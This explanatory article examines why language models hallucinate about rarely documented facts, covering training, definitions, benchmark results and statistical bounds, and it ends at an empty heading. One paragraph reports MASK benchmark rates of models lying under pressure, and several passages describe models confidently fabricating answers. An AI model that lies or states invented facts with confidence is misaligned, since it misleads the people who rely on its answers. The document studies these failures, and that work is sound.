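# Hallucination in niche knowledge domains of language models, and why generated training data inherits it

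## What a language model learns, and what counts as a hallucination

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. They answer questions on almost any subject in fluent prose, but some of what they state is false. Researchers call these false statements hallucinations, and they are most common for facts that rarely appear in the text the model learned from.

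In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three popular language models for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). None of the models searched the web. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", Carnegie Mellon, 2002. DeepSeek's R1 gave "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", Harvard, 2005. Meta's Llama 4 Scout gave "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", MIT, 2007. The real dissertation is "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning", Carnegie Mellon, 2001. Any of the three titles could belong to a real thesis in the field, and ChatGPT had the right university, so a reader who saw only one answer would have little reason to doubt it.

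Describing this error exactly takes some knowledge of how developers train these models.

### Next-token training

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), uses the example "So long and thanks for". With only four candidates for the next word, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

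In pretraining, developers have the model predict each token in an enormous body of text, mostly web pages, from the real tokens before it. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside its neural network, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. This procedure is called next-token training, and the resulting model is called a base model. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 405 billion weights and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens.

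The quantity that training pushes down is the cross-entropy loss. At one position it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, and over a text of T predictions it is the average:

$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log p(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

If the text continues with "all", the loss at that position is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If it continues with "that", the loss is about 2.53.

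Suppose a phrase occurs ten times in the corpus, followed seven times by "Boston" and three times by "Chicago". The loss is lowest when the model gives Boston a probability of 0.7 and Chicago 0.3. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) calls this target the empirical next-token distribution, which is how often each token follows a given context in the training data. The loss does not depend on whether the text is true, so if the three Chicago documents are mistaken, the best-scoring model still writes "Chicago" three times in ten.

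Pretraining also does not mark any continuation as wrong. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) explains that the loss directly raises the probability of the token that occurred, and the others fall only because probabilities must add up to one. A true date that is missing from the corpus therefore loses probability in the same way as a false one.

Most long passages occur only once in the training data, so a model cannot predict text well just by recording which words followed which. It has to generalise and learn facts. For example, it can better predict the words after "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is" if it has learned that Virginia Woolf wrote the book. A model's parametric knowledge is the information it can produce from its weights alone, without search or supplied documents.

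### From probabilities to text

A trained model produces only probabilities, so a rule is needed to choose each token. The chapter *Large Language Models*, from an earlier draft of the same textbook, describes the usual ones. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. It gives the same text for the same prompt, and its output tends to be generic and repetitive. Random sampling chooses tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so "that" has an 8% chance of being chosen. Most systems adjust these probabilities with a setting called temperature, which divides the model's raw scores before they become probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and at 0.1 it reaches 0.95. At 10, the four words are almost equally likely. The system then adds the chosen token to the context, and the model predicts the next one.

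The best decoding rule depends on the goal. *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs* (2025) proves that random sampling is consistent for reproducing the distribution of the training text, whereas only a deterministic rule can be consistent for matching a correct sequence in as many places as possible. Neither goal is to produce true statements. Lowering the temperature makes answers more repeatable, and if the most likely title is invented, greedy decoding will produce it every time.

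### Post-training and retrieval

A base model continues the text it is given, which often doesn't answer the request. Jurafsky and Martin cite an early GPT model that was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and responded with a similar request about the theory of gravity. Developers correct this in post-training, which turns the base model into an assistant. They begin with instruction tuning, which is more next-token training on tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions paired with suitable responses. Only the response tokens count towards the loss.

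In preference training, a person or another model picks the better of two responses, and the algorithm raises the probability of the chosen one and lowers that of the rejected one. Unlike earlier stages, this gives the model a direct signal about what not to write. But the preferred response may be false. In one pair that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce, the preferred answer to whether ketchup is a smoothie states that Americans call all bottled processed foods smoothies. A further stage rewards correct solutions to problems whose answers a program can check, such as those in mathematics.

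All of this changes the weights. A model can also use text in its context, which leaves the weights unchanged. Fetching that text is called retrieval. The model writes a search query, a program runs it and adds the results to the context, and the model continues from there. In one trace in the textbook, the model is asked what besides the Apple Remote can control the program the remote was designed for. It searches for the remote and finds the program's name, Front Row. A search for that name fails, but a search for "Front Row (software)" succeeds, and the model answers that the keyboard's function keys can also control the program. The dissertation answers, by contrast, relied on parametric knowledge alone.

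### A definition and its rivals

The meaning of "hallucination" has changed over time. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to machine translation research, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then applied it to anything in a summary that the document did not support, whether or not it was true. Once models were answering questions without a document, many writers used it to mean false statements about the world.

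That last sense is the most useful for tracing errors from one model to another. A hallucination is a fluent, plausible but false statement by a model, and to fabricate is to produce one. Kalai and colleagues similarly call hallucinations "plausible falsehoods".

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) argue in *HalluLens* that hallucination should instead be defined as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or its prompt. They treat falsity as a separate problem, which they call "factuality". In their example, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is asked in late 2024 which Summer Olympics was the latest, and it names the Tokyo Games of 2021. The answer is false, since Paris had hosted the Games that summer, but they do not count it as a hallucination because it is consistent with the training data.

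Bang and colleagues' definition has some merit because it lets evaluators judge a model against the information it had, without first settling disputed questions of fact. But outsiders can rarely inspect a leading model's training data, and Bang and colleagues had to assume that the models they tested had trained on Wikipedia. People who later read a model's sentence, and models later trained on it, also get no record of where it came from. If nothing in the training data is false or out of date, every hallucination in the plain sense is also one under this definition, because, as Kalai and colleagues note, correct data cannot support a false statement. But Bang and colleagues also count some true statements as hallucinations. In another of their examples, a supplied document puts the 2024 Games somewhere other than Paris, and a model asked where they took place according to the document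 answers "Paris". Although the answer is true, they call it a hallucination because it contradicts the prompt.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* that an error should count as a hallucination only if the model expresses it confidently. They audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought hallucination should be distinguished from expressed uncertainty, and 4 had done so in their own work. The plain definition already captures most of this distinction if evaluators judge the claim the model actually made. For example, "I don't know" is an abstention and contains no false claim about a thesis, while "the title may be X" claims less than "the title is X".

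### Neighbouring errors

Because the definition concerns only the sentence, some of the errors below are hallucinations with a particular history, and others fall outside it altogether.

A copied falsehood counts as a hallucination because it is false, but the error was already in the training data. Web text contains many myths and misprints, and base models reproduce some of them. A separate term for copied falsehoods is useful because one model can invent a false sentence and the next can train on it and repeat it.

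An outdated fact was true when someone wrote it down. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) follows a taxonomy that lists outdated knowledge among the causes of hallucination, while Bang and colleagues take the opposite view. Much of the disagreement disappears if the claim includes a date. For example, "as of September 2023, the latest Summer Games were in Tokyo" is true.

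When a model contradicts its prompt, its output is judged against the supplied text. Liu and colleagues imagine a summary stating that a company's revenue exceeded analysts' expectations when the article reported that it missed them. Researchers may disagree about what counts as a hallucination when the text conflicts with the world. For example, a model told that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and then asked where he lives, might reply that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call that a hallucination, while a researcher on general question answering might not. Liu and colleagues conclude that an evaluator must state in advance what counts as the reference, what the model can see and which source takes precedence in a conflict. For questions about rare facts with no document in the prompt, the reference is the world.

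A model can make a reasoning error even when it has all the facts it needs. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, give the example of a model that computes 5+5×5 as 50. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The related R1 model spelled the word out letter by letter first and got the right answer, 1. Wrong answers like V3's are often plausible, but they reveal little about what a model knows about the world.

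*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief with the intent that the receiver accept it. It takes a model's belief to be its consistent answer under neutral questioning, then asks about the same matter in a prompt that pressures the model to mislead. Among ten models whose results it lists, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Under this definition, a model with a mistaken belief could lie by stating something true. By contrast, *HACK* (2025) calls a hallucination "dishonest" whenever it departs from the model's internal knowledge, with no mention of intent. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) regards honesty as having no operational definition when researchers cannot tell what a model assesses as true. The question about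 the dissertation was neutral and gave the model no reason to mislead.

A claim is unverifiable when the evidence consulted neither supports nor contradicts it. *HAD* (2025) places unverifiable information under "fact fabrication", a kind of hallucination. Alansari and Luqman illustrate a similar category with a model that names Sarah Collins as the first person to travel to Mars, in 2022, but that claim is plainly false, because nobody has been to Mars. In their better example, a model correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797, a detail that is missing from the reference answer but may well be true. Liu and colleagues sort claims into true, false and unknown, and only a false one makes the output a hallucination. That is the right rule, but whether a claim is unknown depends on the search as well as the claim. A search of one encyclopaedia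 might leave Kalai's thesis title unknown when the university library has it on record.

### Hard cases

If a model doesn't know someone's birth month and names one at random, it hallucinates eleven times in twelve on average. A correct guess is not a hallucination by the plain definition, although the model arrived at it in the same way. This is uncomfortable but correct, since a reader of the lucky answer ends up with a true belief. A count of false answers therefore understates how often a model guesses. ChatGPT's "Carnegie Mellon" may have come from knowledge or luck, and we can't tell which from one answer.

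Kim and colleagues offer a partial test of whether a model can access the knowledge needed to answer a question it got wrong. They ask the question again, varying the wording, instructions and sampling settings but adding no information. If the model answers any version correctly, they treat the knowledge as accessible and call the original error a semantic illusion. If it answers every version confidently but wrongly, they call the error a confabulation. The labels become fairly stable after about ten paraphrases. But for the semantic illusions, the median share of correct answers over thirty paraphrases was only 0.17 for a Gemma model and 0.13 for a Llama model. Guessing could do as well on a question with few possible answers, so one correct answer in many attempts is weak evidence of knowledge.

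Some claims are true or false even though nobody can check them. If no record survives of what a medieval clerk ate on a particular day, a model that happens to state it correctly has not hallucinated, but no evaluator could confirm the answer. Measured hallucination rates therefore cover only claims that someone could check.

Hallucination rates also depend on whether whole responses or single statements are counted. ChatGPT's answer about the dissertation gives a false title, a false year and the correct university. Kalai and colleagues count any response with at least one falsehood as one error. Other evaluations, such as the HALoGEN benchmark, check each statement separately, which would make this answer two-thirds false.

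### Training data that models write

Developers also train models on text that other models wrote. The model that writes the text is the generator, the model that trains on it is the student, and the text is a generated corpus. A generated corpus can also be used for reference or testing.

The generator may write encyclopaedia entries, lessons or stories from its parametric knowledge. It may instead rewrite existing documents, which supply most of the facts. It can also write question-answer pairs, with or without a source document, or supply labels, such as a grade for an answer or a choice between two responses, as in the preference training described above. Jurafsky and Martin mention another variant, constitutional AI, in which developers write a set of principles and use it to generate training data.

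Kalai's dissertation could appear in any of these. A biography written from memory might contain an invented title. A rewritten library record would contain the real title unless the generator altered it. A question-answer pair could give the invented title as the reference answer, and a label could mark it correct.

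## Niche knowledge: how thin coverage is measured and how accuracy falls with it

A piece of niche knowledge is a fact that few documents in a model's training text state, such as the title of someone's doctoral dissertation. Niche facts can still be important. A dangerous interaction between two uncommon drugs may matter a great deal to a hospital pharmacist, even if only a handful of papers describe it.

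Most facts are niche. In a survey of the subject, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, describe web text as roughly following a power law, in which a few facts turn up very often and most turn up rarely. Researchers call the rare majority the long tail. The simplest such law is Zipf's, under which the fact ranked r-th by frequency appears 1/r times as often as the most common one. If the most common fact appears in a million documents, the number of documents for the fact at rank r is

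$$n(r) = \frac{1{,}000{,}000}{r}$$

The thousandth most common fact then appears in 1,000 documents and the hundred-thousandth in only 10. A million facts appear at least once, but 90% of them appear in fewer than ten documents, and about half appear in exactly one. The most common 1% account for about 70% of all mentions, so a model that knew only those facts could answer about 70% of questions drawn in proportion to how often people write about each fact. The facts that appear once make up under 4% of mentions. This share, called the singleton rate, matters to the theory of why models fabricate.

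Real corpora are less regular than this, but the arithmetic shows how a model can score well on popular questions while lacking most recorded facts.

### Counting documents, readers and phrases

The most direct measure of coverage is the number of training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. For the question of who wrote "A Room of One's Own", these are the documents that mention both the book and Virginia Woolf. A program called an entity linker matches each name in the corpus to an entry in a catalogue, so that "Woolf" and "Virginia Woolf" count as the same person. The count is approximate, because the linker makes mistakes and a page can mention the book and Woolf without saying who wrote it. Counting also requires access to the training text.

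An easier measure of coverage is the number of times people open the Wikipedia page about the question's subject. These counts are public, and they work for models whose training data is secret. But they measure readers' interest, and little may have been written about a subject that many people look up.

Researchers can also search an open corpus for exact phrases. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, did this for RedPajama, a public corpus of 1.3 trillion tokens used to train a family of open models. They built a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. All occurrences of a phrase are therefore adjacent in the list, so a program can find and count them quickly. For each question, they counted runs of one to five tokens, as well as key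 phrases that GPT-4o picked out.

Their counts predicted errors only weakly. They scored each measure by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On questions answered without a source document, the frequency of the question's wording scored about 0.6. The probability that the model gave to its own answer predicted errors better on every test. Adding phrase counts to that probability helped a little on trivia questions, raising the accuracy of the best error detector from 77.6% to 78.1%. On a second set of questions, drawn from a test called NQ-Open, adding the counts raised the best result from 64.2% to 73.3%.

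Phrase counts are a poor substitute for counting the documents that contain a fact. One of the researchers' own examples suggests why the signal is so weak. The question asks which two authors were responsible for the *Communist Manifesto*, "published on Feb 21, 1848". The fragment "Published on Feb" occurs thousands of times in the web part of the corpus and never in the Wikipedia part, and neither count has anything to do with Marx and Engels. Zhang and colleagues also found that when a model's answer was a very frequent phrase, it was often false, which they attributed to memorised or templated text.

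### The experiments of 2023

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues counted the training documents relevant to each question in tests such as TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. They used models whose training text they could search. For BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, accuracy on TriviaQA rose from about 25% on questions with around ten relevant documents to more than 55% on those with around ten thousand.

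That correlation might have had another cause, for instance if questions about rare facts were also harder to understand. Kandpal and colleagues therefore removed the relevant documents for a sample of questions and retrained a model on the remaining data. Accuracy on those questions fell, and since the questions had not changed, the missing documents must have caused the drop. Zhang and colleagues also describe the relationship as causal.

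In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Alex Mallen and colleagues instead measured a subject's popularity by page views. They made PopQA, about 14,000 questions, by putting entries from the public database Wikidata into fixed templates, such as one asking for a person's occupation. Accuracy fell as the subjects became less popular, and larger models improved mainly on the popular ones. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a model with 6 billion weights got 16% right, and a much larger GPT-3 model got 19%.

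The two measures have different flaws, so their agreement gives the finding some support. A later comparison suggests that the design of the network matters much less than the data, at least in small models. *From Architecture to Output* (Sadi, Tasin and Naeem, 2026) tested two base models with 2.8 billion weights each, which were trained on the same public corpus but combine the words of their context in different ways. Each model correctly answered 3 of 200 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and both gave false answers to the same 182. Because both scores were so close to zero, the test could have missed a small difference between the models.

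### Accuracy and hallucination rate in current models

Outsiders can't repeat Kandpal's count for Claude or GPT-6 because the training text is private. They test these models on obscure questions without knowing how often each fact occurred in that text. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives a typical example: on which US television station did the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect* debut?

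They list AA-Omniscience among the tests that need this kind of knowledge. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, the humanities and social sciences, science and engineering, health, law, and software. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs the test, and in October 2026 it released version 1.1, which drops questions that had become too easy and corrects ambiguous ones (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The new version has 3,000 questions, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

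The test reports two figures that readers easily confuse. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate over the remaining questions only:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

A model can have both high accuracy and a high hallucination rate. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September, Artificial Analysis (2026) tested it on the older questions and measured an accuracy of 67.2%, the highest so far, and a hallucination rate of 72.6%. The model attempted 93.4% of the questions. Out of every 1,000, it answered 672 correctly and declined 66. Of the other 262, about 238 were wrong and 24 partly right, based on the two rates. The 238 wrong answers are 72.6% of the 328 questions it did not answer correctly,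 but only 24% of all the questions.

The model with the highest accuracy up to then still gave a false answer to nearly three-quarters of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. Its predecessor, Claude Fable 5, had an accuracy of 65.4% and a hallucination rate of 63.6%, or 654 right and 220 wrong answers per thousand questions. The newer model gave 18 more correct answers per thousand, but also 18 more false ones.

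A model with a higher hallucination rate doesn't necessarily give more false answers. Suppose a weaker model answers 200 of 1,000 questions correctly and half of the other 800 wrongly. Its hallucination rate would be only 50%, but it would give 400 false answers, compared with Fable 5.1's 238. Each model's rate also covers a different set of questions, the ones it didn't answer correctly, and these become more obscure as a model learns more.

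A low hallucination rate can be just as misleading. In an earlier snapshot of results from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion weights, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A model that small probably achieved this by declining almost every question it would have answered wrongly, and possibly some it would have answered correctly.

Artificial Analysis therefore also publishes a net score, which rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals. It runs from −100 to 100, and a model with as many wrong answers as right ones gets 0. On version 1.1, before the newest models were added, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Carbon got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but its net score of 46 implies that it got 22% wrong.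 Because Fable 5.1 gave about 9 more correct answers per 100 questions than Carbon but 17 more wrong ones, it might suit someone who plans to check every answer, but Carbon is the better choice for copying answers into a reference work.

The pattern continued in November. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) places GPT-6.2 Astra second on accuracy, behind only Claude Fable 5.2, but with a hallucination rate of 59%. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol had a rate of 55%. Models have still improved a lot in a year. At the test's launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly, which gave them net scores below zero. Yona and colleagues argue that most of this kind of progress has come from putting more facts into the models, and that the models have improved less at telling what they know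 from what they don't. The step from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 fits this account, although Carbon's low rate shows that a developer can also get a well-informed model to decline to answer.

### Names, dates, difficulty and language

A model can fail on an obscure question for reasons other than thin coverage, and some well-known results mix these together.

Obscure people and places often share their names with others. If a question asks for the occupation of John Smith, the model may give the correct occupation of a different John Smith. Xion, Hadler and colleagues (2026), in *LongTailQA*, found that between 8% and 30% of the long-tail questions in PopQA and two similar tests referred to something whose name was not unique. When they used Wikipedia's knowledge graph to clarify these references, accuracy improved by up to 24.7%. Some of the decline that Mallen and colleagues measured must therefore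 come from ambiguous questions. Ambiguity can't explain the effect Kandpal and colleagues found when they removed documents, though, because the wording of the questions stayed the same. Xion and colleagues also found that clearer questions helped models with retrieval significantly more than models answering from memory, probably because a precise name helps a search find the right page but can't supply a fact that the weights lack.

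Recent events are a separate problem from thin coverage. Thousands of articles covered the Paris Olympics, but they came too late for the model that named the Tokyo Games as the latest. Newer training data fixes this, but a fact stated in only two documents stays rare however late the data ends. Badhe and colleagues distinguish this "new tail" from what they call the forgotten past, older history that current web text seldom discusses. They say the forgotten past is most affected where archives were digitized late or unevenly. It is niche knowledge in the ordinary sense. Having few documents on a subject also differs from having none. *HalluHard* (2026), a test of hallucination in long conversations, includes short questions on art and research. On these, it found that models were more likely to abstain when asked about invented items than about niche ones.

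A question's difficulty is also distinct from the rarity of its subject. A question about a dissertation title takes no reasoning, while a hard physics problem may need only textbook facts. HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 expert-level questions, is split evenly between reasoning and knowledge. Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both got 78% of the reasoning questions right, but only 58% and 50% of the knowledge questions. The two halves contain different questions, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure the effect of rarity. Still, weak reasoning probably doesn't explain why these models fail to name an obscure television station.

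Two overlapping effects can make a model less accurate in smaller languages. A fact that is common in Amharic writing may be rare in a training corpus that contains little Amharic, which is ordinary thin coverage. But the model may also handle the language itself badly. Tokenisers, the programs that cut text into tokens, mostly suit English and break words from smaller languages into many fragments. Badhe and colleagues cite severe drops in performance on Amharic and on Sepedi, a South African language. They also cite a test in which models failed at reasoning problems in African American Vernacular English that they reliably solved in standard English. Those models could clearly do the reasoning, and the phrasing caused the failures. Asking for the same fact in two languages can separate the effects. If a model answers correctly in English and incorrectly in Amharic, the fact is in its weights.

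The amount of text in a language is also an imperfect measure of how well a culture is covered. According to Badhe and colleagues, models accurately rank American holidays by popularity but do much worse for regions with less online text, such as Sub-Saharan Africa and Southeast Asia. In Arabic, which has hundreds of millions of speakers, *HalluScore* (2026) found that most models hallucinated more on cultural questions than on factual questions overall. The cultural questions were among those designed to mislead models, so thin coverage may explain only part of the difference.

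### Specialist fields

The published AA-Omniscience charts can't show whether models are less reliable in law than in medicine, because Artificial Analysis rescales the scores within each field, from the worst model to the best. It does the same for programming languages within software. The charts can still help someone pick a model for legal questions. Jackson and colleagues conclude that users who need knowledge should choose a model by its results in their own field.

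Badhe and colleagues report in the MIMIC-RD study that open models failed to predict about 60% of patients' rare diseases, even though the prompts included the relevant signs and symptoms. This figure measures missed diagnoses rather than hallucinations, because a model can leave a disease off its list without saying anything false. It does show that describing the patient is not enough when the model knows little about the disease.

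The same pattern appears in law. Badhe and colleagues write that models can do well on standard bar exam questions but frequently hallucinate about local statutes, the procedural rules of lower courts and seldom-cited cases. Bar exams test doctrines that textbooks and course notes repeat often. Few people write about a county court's filing rules, though a lawyer might want to look them up.

The errors also resemble real material from their field. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) collects examples from earlier tests, including wrong drug interactions and invented clinical trial results in medicine, and plausible but incorrect figures in finance. In software, some errors concern APIs, the named commands through which one program uses another. A programmer will usually discover a nonexistent command when running the code, but someone reading an invented trial result gets no such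 warning.

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 questions, some "niche" and some general, to five open-weight models: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next and Nemotron 3 Super. When the models attempted an answer, they were wrong on 57.4% of niche questions and 34.0% of general ones. The gap was between 21 and 25 percentage points for every model. These figures replace those in an earlier release, which counted many requests for clarification as wrong answers.

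The result is weaker evidence about rare facts than it seems. Each question came in two versions, one with its main subject removed, so "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The headline figures combine both versions. The niche questions were also chosen by source, with no count of how often their answers appear in training text. Of the 64 niche questions, 34 came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Those subjects are widely discussed on the web, so a wrong answer may well be a falsehood copied from there. Another 28 came from a clinical knowledge exam and 2 from a law exam, far too few to support conclusions about law.

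With the complete wording, the models got 18.4% of their attempted TriviaQA questions wrong, 45.3% of those from TruthfulQA and 58.3% of those on clinical knowledge. Of the 142 exam questions, which were originally multiple-choice, 14 referred to answer options that the models never saw. Leaving those out widens the overall gap slightly, to 54.5% against 28.6%. The models seem to do worse on these specialist questions than on trivia, but the experiment can't show how much of the difference comes from thin coverage.

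Sadi and colleagues also recorded whether the models hedged without being asked to, with phrases such as "I think" or "might". Across niche and general questions together, 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge, ranging from 60.8% for Gemma 4 to 82.5% for Nemotron. A few of these used words like "likely" or "generally", which the scoring rules counted separately from hedges, so the true share of unqualified errors is somewhat lower. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% against 40.2%), but hedging was a weak way to tell right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of only 0.56.

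## Why next-token training yields false specifics about rare facts

In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew the date. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. Sparse coverage in the training data explains why the model didn't know the birthday, but not why it gave a date anyway.

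The best-developed explanation is statistical. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a base model that fits its training text well must fabricate what they call arbitrary facts, even if every statement in that text is true. These are facts that no one can work out from other facts, such as birthdays or what a stranger had for lunch last Tuesday. Their proof covered models that write statements without a prompt. Kalai and colleagues extended it in 2025 to models that answer questions and can abstain. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) is a revised version published in *Nature*.

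### Recognising a falsehood and writing one

Some plausible statements of a given kind, such as sentences that give someone's birthday, are valid, and the rest form the set of falsehoods, E. Kalai and colleagues imagine a test that mixes equal numbers of valid statements from the training distribution and falsehoods picked at random from E. Any language model can be used to classify these statements. Those to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of falsehoods, are accepted as valid, and the others are rejected.

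A model that does badly on this test must also write falsehoods. Suppose it accepts a tenth of the falsehoods. Each of those has a probability above 1/|E|, so together they make up more than a tenth of what the model writes. Now suppose instead that it rejects a tenth of the valid text. If its output resembles real text, about a tenth of that output must also consist of statements it rejects. Each of these has a probability of at most 1/|E|, and valid statements are far fewer than false ones, so nearly all of that tenth is false. Adding the two cases together gives

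$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{test}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, err_test is its error rate on the test, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The factor of two appears because each kind of item makes up only half of the test. The last term, δ, measures how much the model's output differs from real text.

The inequality turns a question about writing into one about classification, which researchers understand much better. A model can learn to reject "Greatings" because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow none. Suppose the training text never gives a certain woman's birthday, and the model spreads its probability evenly over the 365 possible dates. Each date gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects the true date along with all the false ones. It therefore misclassifies all the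 valid examples, which make up half the test, and the inequality puts its error rate close to 100%. The actual rate is 364 in 365, since only one date is right.

### Why training makes a model calibrated

Let A be the set of statements the model accepts. If p(A) is the share of real text that falls in A, and p̂(A) is the share of the model's own output that does, then

$$\delta = |\hat{p}(A) - p(A)|$$

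A model with a δ of zero is calibrated in this limited sense. Suppose that 80% of real text falls in A but 90% of the model's output does. Making all the accepted statements slightly less probable, and the others slightly more probable to compensate, would lower the cross-entropy loss. Kalai and colleagues show that the loss initially changes at a rate of exactly δ under this kind of rescaling. As long as δ is above zero, this simple adjustment would reduce the loss, and training will tend to make it if the network is flexible enough.

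This requirement is weak enough that a model giving every possible string the same probability would meet it. It also concerns how often statements occur in text, unlike the more familiar requirement that a forecaster who is 70% sure should be right 70% of the time. People who write down a birthday usually know it, so text contains many sentences that give a date and very few that start to give one and then admit ignorance. A base model that answered "I don't know" about every unfamiliar name would match such text badly.

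Kalai and Vempala illustrate the conflict between predicting text well and writing true sentences with the example that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. "Sandwich" is a good suggestion for a phone keyboard to show after "tuna". But if a model uses such predictions to write whole sentences about people's lunches, most of those sentences will be false.

### Estimating the unseen share

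The amount of fabrication depends on how many facts the training data lacks. Statisticians use the term "missing mass" for the chance that the next statement drawn from the same source gives a fact that the sample doesn't contain. Nobody can observe it directly, but Alan Turing estimated it as the share of the sample made up of items that occur exactly once. I. J. Good published this estimate in 1953.

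To see why this works, suppose a sample of 1,000 birthday statements includes 200 about people who appear nowhere else in it. A statement removed at random has a 20% chance of being about someone the other 999 don't mention, and a newly drawn statement has nearly the same chance of being about someone the sample doesn't mention.

For training data, this share is the singleton rate. The number of singletons roughly indicates how much the model has not seen. The model may still get the singletons themselves right, because it has seen those birthdays and may remember them.

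For arbitrary facts with one correct answer each, Kalai and colleagues prove that the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

In this version, err is the chance that the base model gives a false answer to a question drawn from the training distribution, and sr is the singleton rate, not counting replies such as "I don't know". For a question c, |E_c| is the number of possible wrong answers, and the formula uses the question with the fewest. N is the number of training examples, ln is the natural logarithm, and δ is again the departure from calibration.

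With 100 million birthday examples and a singleton rate of 20%, the second term subtracts about 0.5 percentage points, because each question has 364 wrong answers. The third term, which allows for chance in the sample, subtracts about 1.5. The base model's error rate on birthdays must therefore be at least 18% minus δ. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model does almost this well, with an error rate of at most about 20.1% for the same numbers.

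The allowance for chance grows quickly as the data shrinks. With a million examples, the lower bound drops to about 7.7%. With 10,000, the allowance is about 90 percentage points, so the bound is negative unless more than 90% of the examples are singletons. The theorem would therefore usually give no useful lower bound on the error rate if applied to a small specialist literature on its own, even though the model would still have no way to learn facts missing from its training data.

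Kalai and Vempala's original bound can be stronger here. Its allowance for chance is only 7/√N, or 7 percentage points for 10,000 examples, but it also subtracts 300 times the ratio of true statements to possible false ones. For birthdays, this second term is 300/364, or 82 points, which makes the bound useless. Dissertation titles have so many plausible false versions that the term almost vanishes, and a singleton rate of 20% would then imply a hallucination rate of at least 13%, minus any miscalibration. However, this bound covers only unprompted writing and uses a stricter measure of calibration, which compares the model with real text at every level of probability.

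Both bounds use shares of training examples, which are easy to confuse with shares of facts. Kalai and colleagues summarise their result in terms of facts, writing that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of them. In the idealised Zipf corpus described earlier, about half of all facts appear once, but they account for under 4% of the roughly 14 million mentions. The allowance for chance at that size is also nearly 4%, so the 2025 theorem would not guarantee any minimum error rate. The error rate is also an average weighted towards popular questions, so someone who asks only about obscure people will encounter unseen facts far more often.

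### Word-by-word prediction

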